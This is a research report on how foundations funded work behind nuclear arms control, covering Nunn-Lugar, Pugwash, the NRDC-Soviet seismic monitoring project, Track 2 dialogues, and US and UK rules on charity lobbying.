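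Kutchesfahani gives the final sum for weapons as $500 million, but Congress had reduced it. The U.S. Congress' *Soviet Nuclear Threat Reduction Act of 1991* (1991) allowed the president to transfer up to $400 million from the Pentagon's existing 1992 funds, but did not require him to. Before spending any of it, he had to certify that the recipient was committed to six conditions, which included complying with arms control agreements and respecting human rights. The act also encouraged repayment in oil or minerals. Senator Joseph Biden supported the amendment but thought the conditions illogical, because he believed the United States should take any chance to dismantle Soviet weapons.

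### Who paid for the study

Carnegie is a funder in every account, but the details vary. Bernstein and Wood write that Carnegie funded the Harvard study. Carnegie attributes the study to a Prevention of Proliferation Task Force, which it financed through grants to Brookings. Soskis says that both Carnegie and MacArthur funded the task force, and Kohler says that MacArthur's $5 million paid for much of the policy research behind the law.

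These statements fit together if Carnegie's money reached Harvard through Brookings while MacArthur's mainly supported the broader work on cooperative security. Gloria Duffy, who ran the Pentagon's threat reduction programme in the Clinton years, supports that reading. She wrote in The Commonwealth, the magazine of a San Francisco public affairs forum, that the money for the Harvard and Stanford scholars came primarily from Carnegie. The book's acknowledgements might settle the matter, but Harvard has not put the text online.

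Soskis could not establish whether the study would have been written without the grants. Carter directed a permanent research centre at a rich university, and the study took a few months at most if it began after the coup, so he could probably have written something similar on his salary. It is harder to say whether Harvard would have had such a centre, with staff who understood Soviet command systems, without Ford's money in the 1970s.

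### Research, introductions and earlier support

The best evidence that the research mattered is how senators responded to it. Nunn and Lugar wrote that once their colleagues knew Carter's analysis, domestic hostility to aid to the Soviet Union "paled in comparison to the dangers in question". They called the shift the most abrupt change in Senate opinion they had ever experienced. They had no obvious reason to exaggerate a Harvard professor's influence, although politicians like to say that evidence persuaded their colleagues.

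The floor speeches offer less evidence of the study's influence. Biden, John Chafee, Connie Mack and Joseph Lieberman all spoke at some length for the amendment, and none of them mentioned the study. Ted Stevens of Alaska said that Mikhailov's delegation had made a "very, very compelling case" for assistance. Boren, who had access to classified briefings, cited warnings from the intelligence agencies. Senators don't usually credit private briefings in public, so their silence about the study proves little, but the speeches show that they had other reasons for voting yes.

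Soskis believes the research clearly influenced the content of the law a good deal, though he had not confirmed how much. The two amendments suggest that it had less influence. The version that Nunn withdrew six days before Carter's briefing already included help with transporting, storing and dismantling weapons. The new amendment kept that part and dropped most of the rest. Mack, a Florida Republican, told the Senate that the sponsors had removed humanitarian aid and the retraining of Soviet soldiers and arms workers, and that this made the plan "workable and worthwhile".

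Some of Harvard's ideas may have reached Nunn earlier. A former staff assistant at the Harvard centre, later a senior official, told Kutchesfahani that Nunn had been looking for policy tools and found several in the project. The official also said that Carter did not go to the meeting to pitch a particular programme, and that Nunn's interest had made the Harvard team work faster and with a sharper focus.

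Hamburg's contribution was to put people in touch. One of Kutchesfahani's interviewees called him the "principal instigator" of the meeting on 19 November, and another stressed his personal relationships and the trust people had in him. But Nunn and Lugar already knew Carter and Perry. As chairman of the Armed Services Committee, Nunn could have telephoned Harvard himself, and he and Lugar organised the breakfast without Carnegie. Hamburg probably saved them a few days, which helped because Congress was about to adjourn for the year.

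The senators already knew these experts largely because of meetings that the foundations had paid for over the previous decade. This earlier support may have been the most important of the three contributions, and is also the hardest to document. Soskis found that many sources mention it but none explains in enough detail how the money shaped the field. According to a Brookings report quoted by Kohler, the purposes of MacArthur's effort had become "integral to our research planning". But Kohler warns that drawing a straight line from the grants to the law would be "a gross oversimplification".

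Carnegie stayed involved after the vote, helping to pay for Nunn, Lugar and two other senators to visit Russia and Ukraine in March 1992 with Hamburg, Carter and Perry. Combs reports that the senators then persuaded Congress to add industrial conversion, environmental clean-up and officers' housing to the programme, all of which had been in the failed amendment. They also won Bush's support for more money.

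### Would Congress have acted anyway?

Several of Soskis's sources argue that Carter's briefing made the difference, because Congress rejected the Nunn-Aspin amendment before it and passed a similar plan afterwards. Soskis adds that some senators who had voted against the amendment changed their votes. But the accounts he quotes describe the amendment as withdrawn, not defeated on the floor, so there seems to be no earlier roll call to compare with the 86 to 8 vote for the later plan.

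Much else had changed by 25 November. Nunn now had a Republican partner in Lugar, who says that he approached Nunn himself. The sponsors had cut the unpopular parts of the plan and described the rest as defence spending. That mattered to Robert Byrd, the chairman of the Appropriations Committee, who told the Senate that he usually voted against foreign aid but did not regard this as foreign aid. The news had also worsened. Biden cited a Soviet defence ministry warning from five days earlier that thieves had taken military equipment in some areas and that the army would defend its installations by force.

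The Soviet visitors' influence is a weaker explanation for the sudden change, because Mikhailov made his appeal about three weeks before Nunn and Aspin gave up on their amendment. His appeal alone did not save it, though it may have been more persuasive once the money was only for dealing with weapons.

The size of the majority also counts against the idea that the briefing was decisive. If all 16 senators at the breakfast had voted no, the amendment would still have passed by 70 to 24, though some of them may have persuaded colleagues to support it. According to the act, Bush had already offered to cooperate with Moscow on storing and dismantling weapons. Nunn told the Senate that the administration did not oppose his amendment but had not endorsed it.

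Kutchesfahani gives experts more credit for the programme than Soskis gives foundations. She argues that an epistemic community formed in the five months around the Soviet collapse, devised the policy, spread it through meetings and persuaded Congress that the programme served American security. But this community included Soviet experts and government officials as well as the grantees, so it could have been decisive even if the foundations' contribution was modest. The two accounts are therefore compatible on the main point.

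Kutchesfahani and Soskis disagree about the Soviet visitors' influence. In Kutchesfahani's account, the Soviets, more than anyone else, gave the senators a sense of crisis, and the senators then used the American research to make their case. Stevens's speech and a 1999 article in which Lugar emphasised Russian leaders' warnings support this view. She also believes that the visitors moved the argument from humanitarian aid to national security. Soskis is not convinced, because much of the American research had already treated the weapons as a security problem.

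Two of the visitors, Rogov and Kokoshin, came from an institute that belonged to the Carnegie-supported consortium on cooperative security, according to Wales. She does not say when it was a member, and there is no sign that Carnegie paid for their trip. But some of the apparently independent Soviet pressure may have come through contacts that American donors had helped to build.

Soskis's conclusion that the foundations helped the law pass sooner fits this evidence better than Carnegie's claim that the report led to the law. He reasons that Nunn would have tried again, because he cared intensely about the problem and had knowledgeable staff. In the debate, Byrd said he expected no other suitable spending bill until about February, and Nunn doubted that the United States could achieve as much in February or March as in the next four to eight weeks. If a second attempt had succeeded in the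 spring of 1992, the delay would have been three or four months.

Those months were dangerous because one nuclear state was becoming four. Soskis suggests that the time saved might have kept some material from being left unsecured. That is possible, but the law did not improve security at storage sites that December. The United States and Russia did not sign the agreement governing the work in Russia until June 1992, and spending was slow for years afterwards. An earlier law could still have helped by showing the new governments that American money was available while they were deciding what to do with their weapons.

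Waiting might also have killed the plan. Bush faced re-election in 1992, and his opponents were already attacking him for caring too much about foreigners. Soskis says little about this risk. The 86 to 8 vote suggests it was small, but the vote came after the briefing, so it doesn't show how a bill would have done without one.

### What the programme destroyed

The programme produced few results at first. In the 1990s the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complained that an emergency measure had turned into a Pentagon bureaucracy that had done relatively little. Later totals are evidence against much of that complaint. Bernstein and Wood report the 2009 figures, which come from Lugar, and the 2016 figures come from Duffy's article in The Commonwealth.

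| | By December 2009 | By May 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear warheads | 7,514 | more than 11,000 |
| Long-range missiles and bombers | 1,574 | 2,650 |
| Chemical weapons (metric tons) | 960 | 5,400 |

The columns probably do not count exactly the same things. Duffy includes warheads that the programme only helped to eliminate, and seven more years of work do not easily explain why her figure for missiles and bombers is so much higher than Lugar's. Lugar's list also includes 498 missile sites and 32 nuclear submarines. Both had good reason to present the programme well, Lugar as its co-author and Duffy as one of its former managers.

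Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus agreed within four years to give up the weapons on their territory. Since Russia's invasions of Ukraine in 2014 and 2022, some critics have argued that Ukraine would have been safer keeping them, although it lacked the money to maintain them. The programme also removed weapons-usable material. In 1994 American teams flew 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium out of Kazakhstan, which was enough for 20 to 30 bombs, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York. In 1998 they removed another 8.8 kilograms from Georgia.

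Russia would have destroyed some of its weapons without American help. Biden told the Senate that pledges and agreements already committed Moscow to eliminating half its arsenal. But he also cited an estimate by a Gorbachev aide that the Soviet military, with the means it had, would need 40 years to dismantle the whole arsenal. On that estimate, the programme, too, mostly sped up the process.

The Arms Control Association's *Nunn Lugar's Unfinished Agenda* put the cost of the first seven years at under $3 billion, less than the United States spent each year on missile defence research. Duffy gives a total of more than $15 billion over 25 years, all of it paid by the US government. MacArthur's $5 million grant to Brookings is tiny by comparison, and even a small share of the credit for the law would make the grant look well spent.

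The foundations' grantees also helped to run the programme. Perry became secretary of defense in 1994, and Carter was the assistant secretary responsible for Nunn-Lugar.

Work in Russia lasted a little over twenty years. In 2012 the Russian government said it would not renew the agreement on its existing terms, and the agreement expired in June 2013. A narrower arrangement replaced it and ended the Pentagon's work on dismantling Russian missiles and chemical weapons. In December 2014, after the annexation of Crimea, Russia told the United States it would also stop most of the remaining joint work on guarding nuclear material.

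## Unofficial talks and privately funded technical tests

In October 1991, Viktor Mikhailov told US senators that Moscow could not afford to dismantle its weapons. That month he also attended a private workshop in Washington on what to do with surplus warheads, where Thomas Neff, an MIT physicist, suggested that the Soviet Union dilute the highly enriched uranium from its warheads and sell it as fuel for power stations. Neff then made the case in the *New York Times*, and officials in the Clinton administration took it up. Between 1993 and 2013, the resulting deal used up 500 tons of weapons-grade uranium and earned Russia roughly $17 billion, according to von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran (2026), in *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War*. Two of the three helped organise the workshops. They add that another organiser, Christopher Paine, arranged Mikhailov's meeting with the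 senators.

Few unofficial talks are this well documented. In a typical Track 2 dialogue, a think tank, university or charity picks a subject and invites researchers and retired officials from each side. Serving officials take part only in Track 1.5 talks. Participants speak for themselves and agree to keep most of what they hear confidential. The donor mainly pays for flights, rooms and the convenor's staff. Canadian Government Executive, a magazine for public servants, notes that foundations and some governments have usually covered these costs, which sometimes leads people to suspect the funder of steering the talks.

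Ideas from unofficial talks reach governments when participants brief officials at home or later become officials themselves. Founders Pledge's *Theories of Change for Track 2 Diplomacy* advises donors to ask how this will happen before they fund talks, and not to fund talks that have no link to policymaking. It also recommends that organisers warn participants that some of their counterparts will report everything to their own governments.

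Officials may welcome unofficial talks because they can disown them, and so can explore an idea without committing to it. If a minister proposes a limit on missiles, the other side will treat it as an opening offer and ask for more, but a retired ambassador can suggest the same limit informally without it counting as a government proposal. A 1989 Physics Today article reported that government agencies had often avoided experimental ideas for fear of losing room to manoeuvre, and that some officials saw independent scientists as "scouts mapping out technical territory".

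Choosing participants is difficult because people close to a government can get its attention but tend to repeat its positions, while independent people think more freely but officials may not know or trust them. Canadian Government Executive calls this the autonomy dilemma and suggests only keeping it in mind.

### Pugwash and its patron

The best-known unofficial talks of the Cold War were the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs, which brought together scientists from both sides. They grew out of a 1955 manifesto by Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein. Within days of its publication, the Cleveland industrialist Cyrus Eaton offered to pay for a conference if the scientists held it at his lodge in Pugwash, Nova Scotia. Sachse (2020), in *Patronage Impossible*, recounts that the organisers disliked this condition and equally disliked an offer from the shipping magnate Aristotle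 Onassis, who wanted them to meet in Monte Carlo. They planned to meet in New Delhi instead. When the Suez Crisis disrupted travel, they accepted Eaton's offer and met at his lodge in July 1957.

Eaton alone funded the first two conferences. He also lent the scientists his office staff, who typed up papers overnight and processed nearly 1,000 pages at the second meeting. But the American scientists feared for their reputations because he was a public friend of the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev and liked to talk to reporters. The third conference, in Austria in 1958, relied on Austrian public money, but the Americans still needed donations for their travel. They raised $24,000, including $10,000 from Eaton. In October 1960, three leading American members announced that Eaton would no longer be allowed to support any event.

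The group's independence left it short of money. In *History of Philanthropy Literature Review*, written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky (2019) reports that the US branch thought it needed $50,000 in 1963 (about $410,000 in 2019 dollars) and in most years operated on about half its budget. The Ford Foundation eased the shortage in 1965 and 1966, at one point giving about $20,000 a year.

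Pugwash was very cheap for what it achieved, if the claims about its influence are right. The review that Karnofsky summarises cites people closely involved in the negotiations who credited the conferences with helping to produce the 1963 treaty, which banned all nuclear tests except those underground, and the 1972 ABM Treaty. Mikhail Gorbachev told Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who ran Pugwash for many years, that Pugwash scientists had been crucial in shaping his views. Karnofsky found the case fairly strong but had not seen a detailed study of it.

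Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018) conclude in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* that Pugwash arguably influenced the climate of opinion in which governments made policy, and may also have influenced policy directly. Many of the relevant documents are still classified, and informal talks leave few records. Kraft and colleagues credit Evangelista's book with showing that Pugwash helped create the conditions for the ABM Treaty. Some critics have called Pugwash scientists unwitting assets of Soviet foreign policy. Kraft and colleagues reply that Soviet attempts to influence Western debates are well documented, but that their effect on policy is far from clear.

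The negotiators' tributes are evidence of Pugwash's influence, though a statesman loses nothing by praising scientists. Cameron explains the two treaties in terms of West Germany and Nixon's trouble with Congress, which leaves little for Pugwash to explain. The 1963 treaty also did not ban underground tests, the only kind that scientists still disagreed about how to detect.

### Why seismometers mattered

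A seismometer records the movement of the ground. An underground nuclear explosion sends waves through the rock, and a seismologist can use their size and shape to work out where the explosion was and how big it was, and to tell it apart from an earthquake. Explosions produce relatively more high-frequency waves than earthquakes do. The weaker the explosion, the more it helps to have instruments nearby.

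For decades the United States wanted inspections on Soviet territory and Moscow refused, partly out of fear of spying. Opponents of a test ban also warned that the Soviets might muffle a test by setting it off in a huge cavern, which they claimed could shrink the seismic signal by a factor of 300. A US experiment in a Mississippi salt mine in 1966 found that the signal shrank by a factor of about 60.

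The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1974 to cap underground tests at 150 kilotons, ten times the size of the Hiroshima bomb, but the United States did not ratify the treaty. By the 1980s the Reagan administration was accusing Moscow of likely violations. Much of the evidence rested on a geological mistake. The rock beneath the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan absorbs less seismic energy than the rock beneath Nevada, so a Soviet explosion appears larger on distant seismometers than an American one of the same size.

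Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear testing in August 1985 and invited the United States to do the same. That October, Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist who advised Gorbachev and had attended Pugwash conferences, proposed a private laboratory to detect nuclear tests. "We do not need anyone's permission to make it," he said, and suggested asking people who were worried about nuclear war to fund it.

### The 1986 agreement

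Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), a US environmental group, had a similar idea. At a workshop in Moscow on 22 May 1986, he proposed that the NRDC and the Soviet Academy of Sciences put seismic stations around each country's main test site. The two organizations signed an agreement six days later. Cochran later described the project to the Los Angeles Times as a way "to call the bluff of both parties".

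The NRDC had about a month to get started. It raised roughly $1 million in three weeks, according to Cochran's *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project* (1987). Cochran thanks foundations, individual donors and the public but doesn't name any of them. The Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California lent most of the first instruments, and the US government approved their export in little more than a week. NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) put the first year's cost at $2.4 million. All the American money was private, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gear Put in Desert to Supply Data to Soviets*.

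American and Soviet seismologists set up the first station on 9 July, the same day the Communist Party's Central Committee formally approved the project. Its resolution, *On building seismic stations* (1986), put Velikhov in charge of the Soviet side. The project had faced strong opposition in the Politburo, and the NRDC's speed probably helped it win approval, because by then the Americans and their equipment were already in the country.

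By the end of August there were three stations, each about 200 kilometres from the test site. The Soviets later drilled boreholes up to 100 metres deep so that the permanent instruments would pick up less surface noise.

The American half of the project went badly. The Reagan administration would let Soviet seismologists visit the planned stations around the Nevada site only if they first watched a nuclear test and a demonstration of CORRTEX, its preferred method of verification. CORRTEX uses a cable buried within metres of a bomb to measure the speed of the shock wave. It can estimate the size of a large test that both sides know about, but it cannot detect a secret one. The Soviet government refused the condition, so the seismologists had to stay in California and choose the Nevada sites using slides, maps and rock samples.

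The Soviet military also interrupted the monitoring when Soviet testing resumed in February 1987. Officers flew in to shut down and seal the stations before each explosion, and the stations were off for about half of the next two months. Cochran argued that this did little harm because the stations were meant to detect secret tests, and the NRDC now received advance notice of the announced ones.

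### What the instruments showed

The best test came in September 1987, when the Soviets set off three chemical explosions near the site, two of 10 tons and one of 20. The scientists had chosen these sizes to imitate a one-kiloton nuclear test muffled by a cavern. All three stations recorded strong signals. Waves from an earthquake south of New Zealand arrived shortly before one of the explosions, and the seismologists could easily tell the two signals apart. Charles Archambeau, who led the project's seismic research, concluded that instruments could detect a muffled one-kiloton test from well over 1,000 kilometres away, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Agreements Yield New Seismic Data* (1987).

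The stations also helped with the dispute over alleged Soviet cheating. The United States knew the size of its own tests, so recording them in Kazakhstan showed how much energy the seismic waves lost on the way. In 1988 the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment found the Soviet tests consistent with the limit. *The Soviet-American project to monitor underground nuclear tests* (Amramina and Pilipenko, 2018) also concludes that the accusations were wrong.

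Specialists learned less from the project than the public did. Amramina and Pilipenko, who both work at the Moscow institute that ran the Soviet side, interviewed seismologists from the project and found that these specialists had already known most of the results. In 1979 a Norwegian array had picked out a half-kiloton test in Kazakhstan during the shaking from an earthquake. The donors had paid for a demonstration, so its value depended on whether politicians would respond to it.

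### What governments did next

Within weeks, on 8 August 1986, the House of Representatives voted to stop funding all but the smallest US nuclear tests for a year. Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, had shown members the first seismogram from Kazakhstan. The NRDC said that the project had persuaded key moderates, including Les Aspin, that Soviet attitudes to verification might have changed. But Paine, then on Markey's staff, had started work on the measure early in 1986, before there was any agreement. In Columbia University's *Christopher Paine Oral History*, he recalls that even supporters of a test ban had given the measure no chance. So the stations may have changed some votes, though Gorbachev's year without testing was another good reason to vote yes. House and Senate negotiators dropped the measure before it could become law.

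The stations had a more lasting effect. In 1988 the US government took over their funding with money from the defence budget, although Cochran said the Pentagon had opposed the project. In 1990 the US and Soviet governments agreed new verification rules for the 1974 treaty, and both ratified it. The rules named three Soviet stations where the United States could measure tests. Cochran (1990) told the Senate in *Comments Regarding Monitoring and Security Aspects of the Verification Protocols* that two of them, Arti and Obninsk, originated in the NRDC project.

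The project is much harder to connect to the end of testing. Congress passed a testing moratorium in 1992, six years after the House vote and after the Soviet Union had dissolved. The law also required talks on a full ban, which produced the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. The United States has never ratified the treaty, which is still not in force. Even so, only North Korea is known to have tested nuclear weapons since 1998. In late 2025, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) reported that President Trump appeared determined to resume American testing, though his energy secretary said no explosions were planned "at this time".

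Better verification did not satisfy everyone who had objected to a ban, because some of the objections were never really technical. By October 1987, Cochran said, officials had stopped arguing that verification was impossible and instead said that the United States had to test to keep its weapons reliable. Frank Gaffney, a former Reagan defence official, wrote in 1988 that the longer the two sides spent on techniques for measuring permitted tests, the easier it would be to resist a complete ban.

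### Propaganda and private diplomacy

Moscow used the project as propaganda. The Central Committee's resolution ordered its propaganda department to publicise the stations, with an interview in *Pravda* and a television report featuring the American scientists. One of the American seismologists told the Los Angeles Times that he strongly suspected the Soviets had more than scientific motives, but thought the experiments could still be valuable. He was right about their value, because scientists can check seismograms regardless of the host's motives.

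Visits are easier to arrange, though hosts can't always control what visitors conclude. In September 1987 the NRDC helped three members of Congress visit a Soviet radar station at Krasnoyarsk. They concluded that the radar would violate the ABM Treaty if it ever operated, but that it was badly suited to guiding missile defences, contrary to what the Pentagon had said. Members of the delegation also called it "shoddy", which annoyed the Soviet scientists who had helped them.

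Talks provide less protection against false claims, because a participant may have no way to check a claim about a secret weapon. Founders Pledge suggests debriefing participants afterwards, asking for evidence, and telling officials which claims nobody could confirm.

A private group can also undercut its own government's negotiators. The administration was pressing Moscow to accept CORRTEX while the NRDC was helping Moscow show that seismometers were enough. The NRDC called itself an "honest broker", but it wanted a test ban and briefed members of Congress who were trying to force one on the president. However, it often consulted the State Department and offered to hand the project over to the government. The administration also controlled visas and exports, and could have stopped the equipment from leaving the country.

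The value of unofficial talks also depends on whether the participants have influence. Velikhov had a great deal, but Physics Today (2013) recounts that the Americans who got to know him in 1983 and 1984 were unaware that he belonged to the circle of Gorbachev, who took power in 1985. Donors can ask for well-connected participants, but the value of the meetings depends partly on who gains influence later.

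### Dialogues and studies funded in 2026

Longview Philanthropy says it funds unofficial dialogues to keep channels open between major powers when official diplomacy is frozen. Several grants that the funders' consortium announced in January 2026 have similar aims. These grants are for planned work, and the announcement includes no results.

| Recipient | Subject | Award |
|---|---|---|
| Inter Mediate | Crisis channels and arms control between pairs of nuclear rivals | $440,000 |
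| Carnegie Endowment for International Peace | A positive strategic agenda between China and the West | $190,000 |
| Perry World House | Confidence-building measures between the United States and China | $385,000 |
| Massachusetts Institute of Technology | Whether states could verify the Outer Space Treaty | $600,000 |

The crisis channels may be the hardest to evaluate. A channel is most useful in an emergency, which may never come. If a channel did help to end a crisis, both governments would have reasons not to disclose it. Carnegie Corporation of New York and Founders Pledge, which are paying for the work, could still check whether the right people have agreed to take each other's calls.

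MIT's study and the Council on Strategic Risks' meetings both address the lack of any agreed way to check satellites for nuclear weapons. The study most resembles the seismic project but is much smaller. The NRDC's first-year budget would be about $7 million in today's money, more than the consortium's entire first round.

A feasibility study also needs less from governments than a demonstration does. In July 1989 Velikhov and Cochran borrowed a Soviet cruiser carrying a nuclear-armed missile for a day to test whether instruments could detect the warhead. A neutron detector on a helicopter detected it from 70 metres away. If MIT finds a promising method for satellites, a government would again have to provide a real warhead to test it on.

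## Funding lobbying and public campaigns within the law

In 1986, Edward Markey showed House members the first seismogram from Kazakhstan, which was privately funded, to win votes for a bill. US tax law leaves donors fairly free to pay for evidence but restricts them once they pay someone to argue for the bill itself. The limits depend on the type of organisation paying. These restrictions affect nuclear policy more than most subjects because a treaty needs the consent of two thirds of the Senate, and someone has to fund the campaign to get it.

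### What counts as lobbying

The federal definition is narrower than the everyday one. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Lobbying expenditures, direct lobbying communications, and grass roots lobbying communications*, direct lobbying means giving a view on a specific bill or proposal to a legislator, a legislator's aide, or an official who helps to shape legislation. A message to the public is grassroots lobbying only if it also encourages people to act, for example by printing a senator's phone number or naming the members who are undecided. A newsletter article can praise a pending bill and recommend its passage without being lobbying, as long as it stops there. (Paid advertisements about highly publicised bills face a stricter rule.)

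*Private Foundations and Policymaking*, published by a philanthropy centre at the University of Southern California, calls the legal test for lobbying a "magic words" test, because it depends on what a foundation says rather than what the foundation hopes to achieve. A foundation can tell senators that keeping missiles on high alert is dangerous, even if a bill on the subject is coming, as long as it takes no position on the bill.

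The definition also excludes most presidential decisions. In a letter to a charity, the IRS (2004), the US tax authority, confirmed that the lobbying restrictions do not apply to contact with executive officials about regulations and other policy that needs no legislation. A president does not need Congress's approval to take missiles off alert or promise never to use nuclear weapons first, so a foundation can pay people to press the Pentagon for either. In 2017 several Ploughshares grantees brought nearly half a million signatures supporting no first use to a Senate hearing room. Such a petition would be lobbying if it asked senators to pass a particular bill, but not if it only supported the policy in general.

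The rules are stricter for treaties. A treaty that needs Senate consent counts as legislation from the day the president's representative starts negotiating it with other countries, which can be a year or more before senators see the text.

Two exemptions cover much of what think tanks do. The first is for nonpartisan analysis. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Propaganda influencing legislation* (2012), a study may take a firm position for or against a pending bill if it presents the facts fully and fairly enough for readers to reach their own conclusions. It may name undecided senators, but it loses the exemption if it tells readers to write to them or if it goes only to people on one side of the issue. In one of the regulation's examples, a foundation makes two television programmes about pesticides, one for each side, and loses the exemption because it shows the first at 8 p.m.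 on a Thursday and the second at 7 a.m. on a Sunday.

The other exemption covers technical advice, but only if a committee or other government body requests it in writing and every member of that body can see the answer. A letter from one senator or a phone call from a senator's staff is not enough. When Ashton Carter met with Senate aides in 1991 to draft the Nunn-Lugar amendment, his help would probably not have qualified unless a committee had requested it in writing.

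### What charities and their sister groups may spend

A public charity may lobby as long as lobbying is "no substantial part" of what it does, but "substantial" has no set definition. In *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)*, a report for Congress, Chung (2025) notes that courts have accepted lobbying that made up between 5 and 20 percent of a charity's spending, but that they also consider the time spent on it and its importance to the charity's purpose.

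Charities that want a definite lobbying limit can choose a different test, under section 501(h) of the tax code, which depends only on spending. The limit is a share of what the charity spends on its charitable work, and the share falls as that spending rises. For a charity that spends $2 million a year, the calculation is as follows.

| Part of the budget | Allowance for all lobbying | Of which, appeals to the public |
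|---|---|---|
| First $500,000 | 20% = $100,000 | 5% = $25,000 |
| Second $500,000 | 15% = $75,000 | 3.75% = $18,750 |
| Third $500,000 | 10% = $50,000 | 2.5% = $12,500 |
| Fourth $500,000 | 5% = $25,000 | 1.25% = $6,250 |
| Total | $250,000 | $62,500 |

The charity could spend the whole $250,000 on talking to legislators, but no more than $62,500 on asking the public to do so. The $250,000 limit matches the current table in the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity*. If the charity spent $290,000, it would pay a 25 percent tax on the extra $40,000, or $10,000. It would risk losing its tax exemption only if its lobbying spending averaged more than $375,000 a year over four years, which is 150 percent of the limit. The limit rises with a charity's budget until it reaches its maximum of $1 million at a budget of $17 million.

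The test counts only spending, so unpaid lobbying does not count towards the charity's limit. A retired general could telephone ten senators as a favour without using any of the allowance, though his train fare to Washington would count if the charity paid for it. Even so, Chung cites a 2012 estimate that fewer than 2 percent of eligible charities had chosen this test. Many of the rest presumably never lobby.

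Groups that want to lobby without limit can organise as "social welfare" organisations under section 501(c)(4). Their donors generally cannot deduct gifts from taxable income, and the group may have to say so when it asks for money, according to the IRS's *Donations to Section 501(c)(4) organizations*. For a donor who saves 35 cents in tax on every deductible dollar, a $100 gift to a charity costs $65, while the same gift to a lobbying group costs the full $100. The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in 1983, reasoning that Congress may decline to subsidise lobbying and noting that a group can run both a charity and a lobbying organisation. For example, the Council for a Livable World, which the physicist Leo Szilard founded in 1962, lobbies, while its sister charity, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, publishes research.

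The public does not usually learn who gives to either kind of group, though that may change for foreign money. In July 2026 a House committee held a hearing to advance bills that would make tax-exempt groups disclose foreign funding (Cohn, 2026, *House Republicans target tax-exempt groups with latest bills*).

### What a private foundation may give

The ban on lobbying by private foundations takes the form of a tax high enough to deter any sensible foundation. A foundation owes 20 percent of whatever it spends on lobbying, and a manager who knowingly approved the spending can personally owe 5 percent, up to $10,000. If the foundation does not correct the mistake in time, it owes a further 100 percent of the amount spent.

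Foundation money can still legally end up paying for lobbying. The simplest way is a general support grant to a public charity. If there is no written or spoken agreement that the money will go to lobbying, the foundation owes no tax on the grant, even if the charity later spends all of it on lobbying. A sentence in the grant letter stating that no such agreement exists will normally satisfy the IRS.

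A foundation may fund a single project only up to the project's non-lobbying budget. If a charity plans a $500,000 campaign of research and public education that includes $80,000 of lobbying, a foundation may give up to $420,000. If it gives $450,000, then $30,000 of the grant is taxable and the foundation owes $6,000. The IRS's *Specific project grants* confirms that this is still the rule, and Alliance for Justice's *The Project Grant Rule* (2023) warns that a foundation cannot avoid the limit by splitting the money into two grants.

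The charity has to find the other $80,000 elsewhere, perhaps from individual donors. But the ceiling applies to each foundation separately. The 2004 letter says that a foundation need not consider who else is paying, even when the charity plans to approach only other foundations. Two foundations could therefore give $250,000 each and cover the whole budget, including lobbying, without either owing tax. Joint grants in which each funder signs a separate contract, like those of the 2025 nuclear consortium, would seem to fit this rule, provided the funders had not agreed among themselves and with the charity that the money was for lobbying.

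A foundation may rely on the charity's own budget unless it has reason to doubt it. In one of the regulation's examples, a charity budgets $50,000 a year for lobbying within a $100,000 project but spends $90,000 on lobbying. The foundation that gave it $40,000 owes no tax for the first year. If the foundation learns of the overspending and gives another $40,000, and the charity overspends by the same amount again, $30,000 of the second grant is taxable.

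In another of the examples, a university receives a foundation grant for research on pesticides, its budget includes no lobbying, and it uses some of the money to send a representative to testify on a bill. The foundation owes no tax. Similarly, Carnegie Corporation of New York would have owed no tax when Carter went from briefing senators to drafting their amendment in 1991, so long as nobody at the foundation had agreed to the drafting beforehand.

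### The rules in Britain

Charity law in England and Wales has no equivalent of the $250,000 limit. The Charity Commission's *Campaigning and political activity guidance for charities* (2022) says a charity may put all its resources into political activity for a period, but not permanently, if this supports its charitable purposes. An organisation whose purpose is to change a law or policy cannot be a charity. The commission would refuse to register a group set up to stop a new airport runway, but would accept an environmental group that opposed the runway as part of its work.

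The British definition of political activity is also much wider than the American definition of lobbying, because it covers attempts to change government policy and decisions as well as laws, in Britain or abroad. An American charity can spend its whole budget asking the Pentagon to take missiles off alert, but a British charity whose only activity was asking the Ministry of Defence for a similar change would break the rules. Electoral law applies too during election periods. *Charities and campaigning on political issues guidance*, from the Scottish regulator OSCR, says that charities must register as campaigners if they plan to spend more than £10,000 on certain activities aimed at the public.

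### New START and the Hewlett Foundation

President Obama signed New START with Russia in April 2010, and the Senate approved it that December by 71 votes to 26, six more than it needed. The treaty had counted as legislation since talks began in 2009, so private foundations could not pay anyone to lobby for it. The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation, a private foundation, still played a large part in the campaign for it.

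The Hewlett Foundation started a Nuclear Security Initiative in 2008, after four former senior officials called for a world without nuclear weapons and it looked as though policymakers in Washington might listen. It made 128 grants worth $24.7 million, the last of them in 2014, and then left the field. Over half the money went to five organisations, including $4.5 million to the Carnegie Endowment, $3.3 million to Ploughshares and $3 million to Stanford. Hewlett then hired the consultancy ORS Impact to evaluate the results. Its report, *The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation's Nuclear Security Initiative* (2015), is the most detailed public evaluation of a nuclear grant programme from this period.

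ORS Impact credits the initiative with organising campaigns around research, advocacy and communications, and coordination between groups, a model it calls a three-legged stool. The people it interviewed said that funders had put too much into research before 2008. Organisations wrote reports whether or not anyone in government was considering the subject, and few knew how to deal with the press or Congress. Hewlett funded more advocates, paid ReThink Media to train grantees in communications, and brought funders and grantees together regularly. It also helped the field build relationships with retired military officers and religious leaders, who could reach senators that arms controllers could not.

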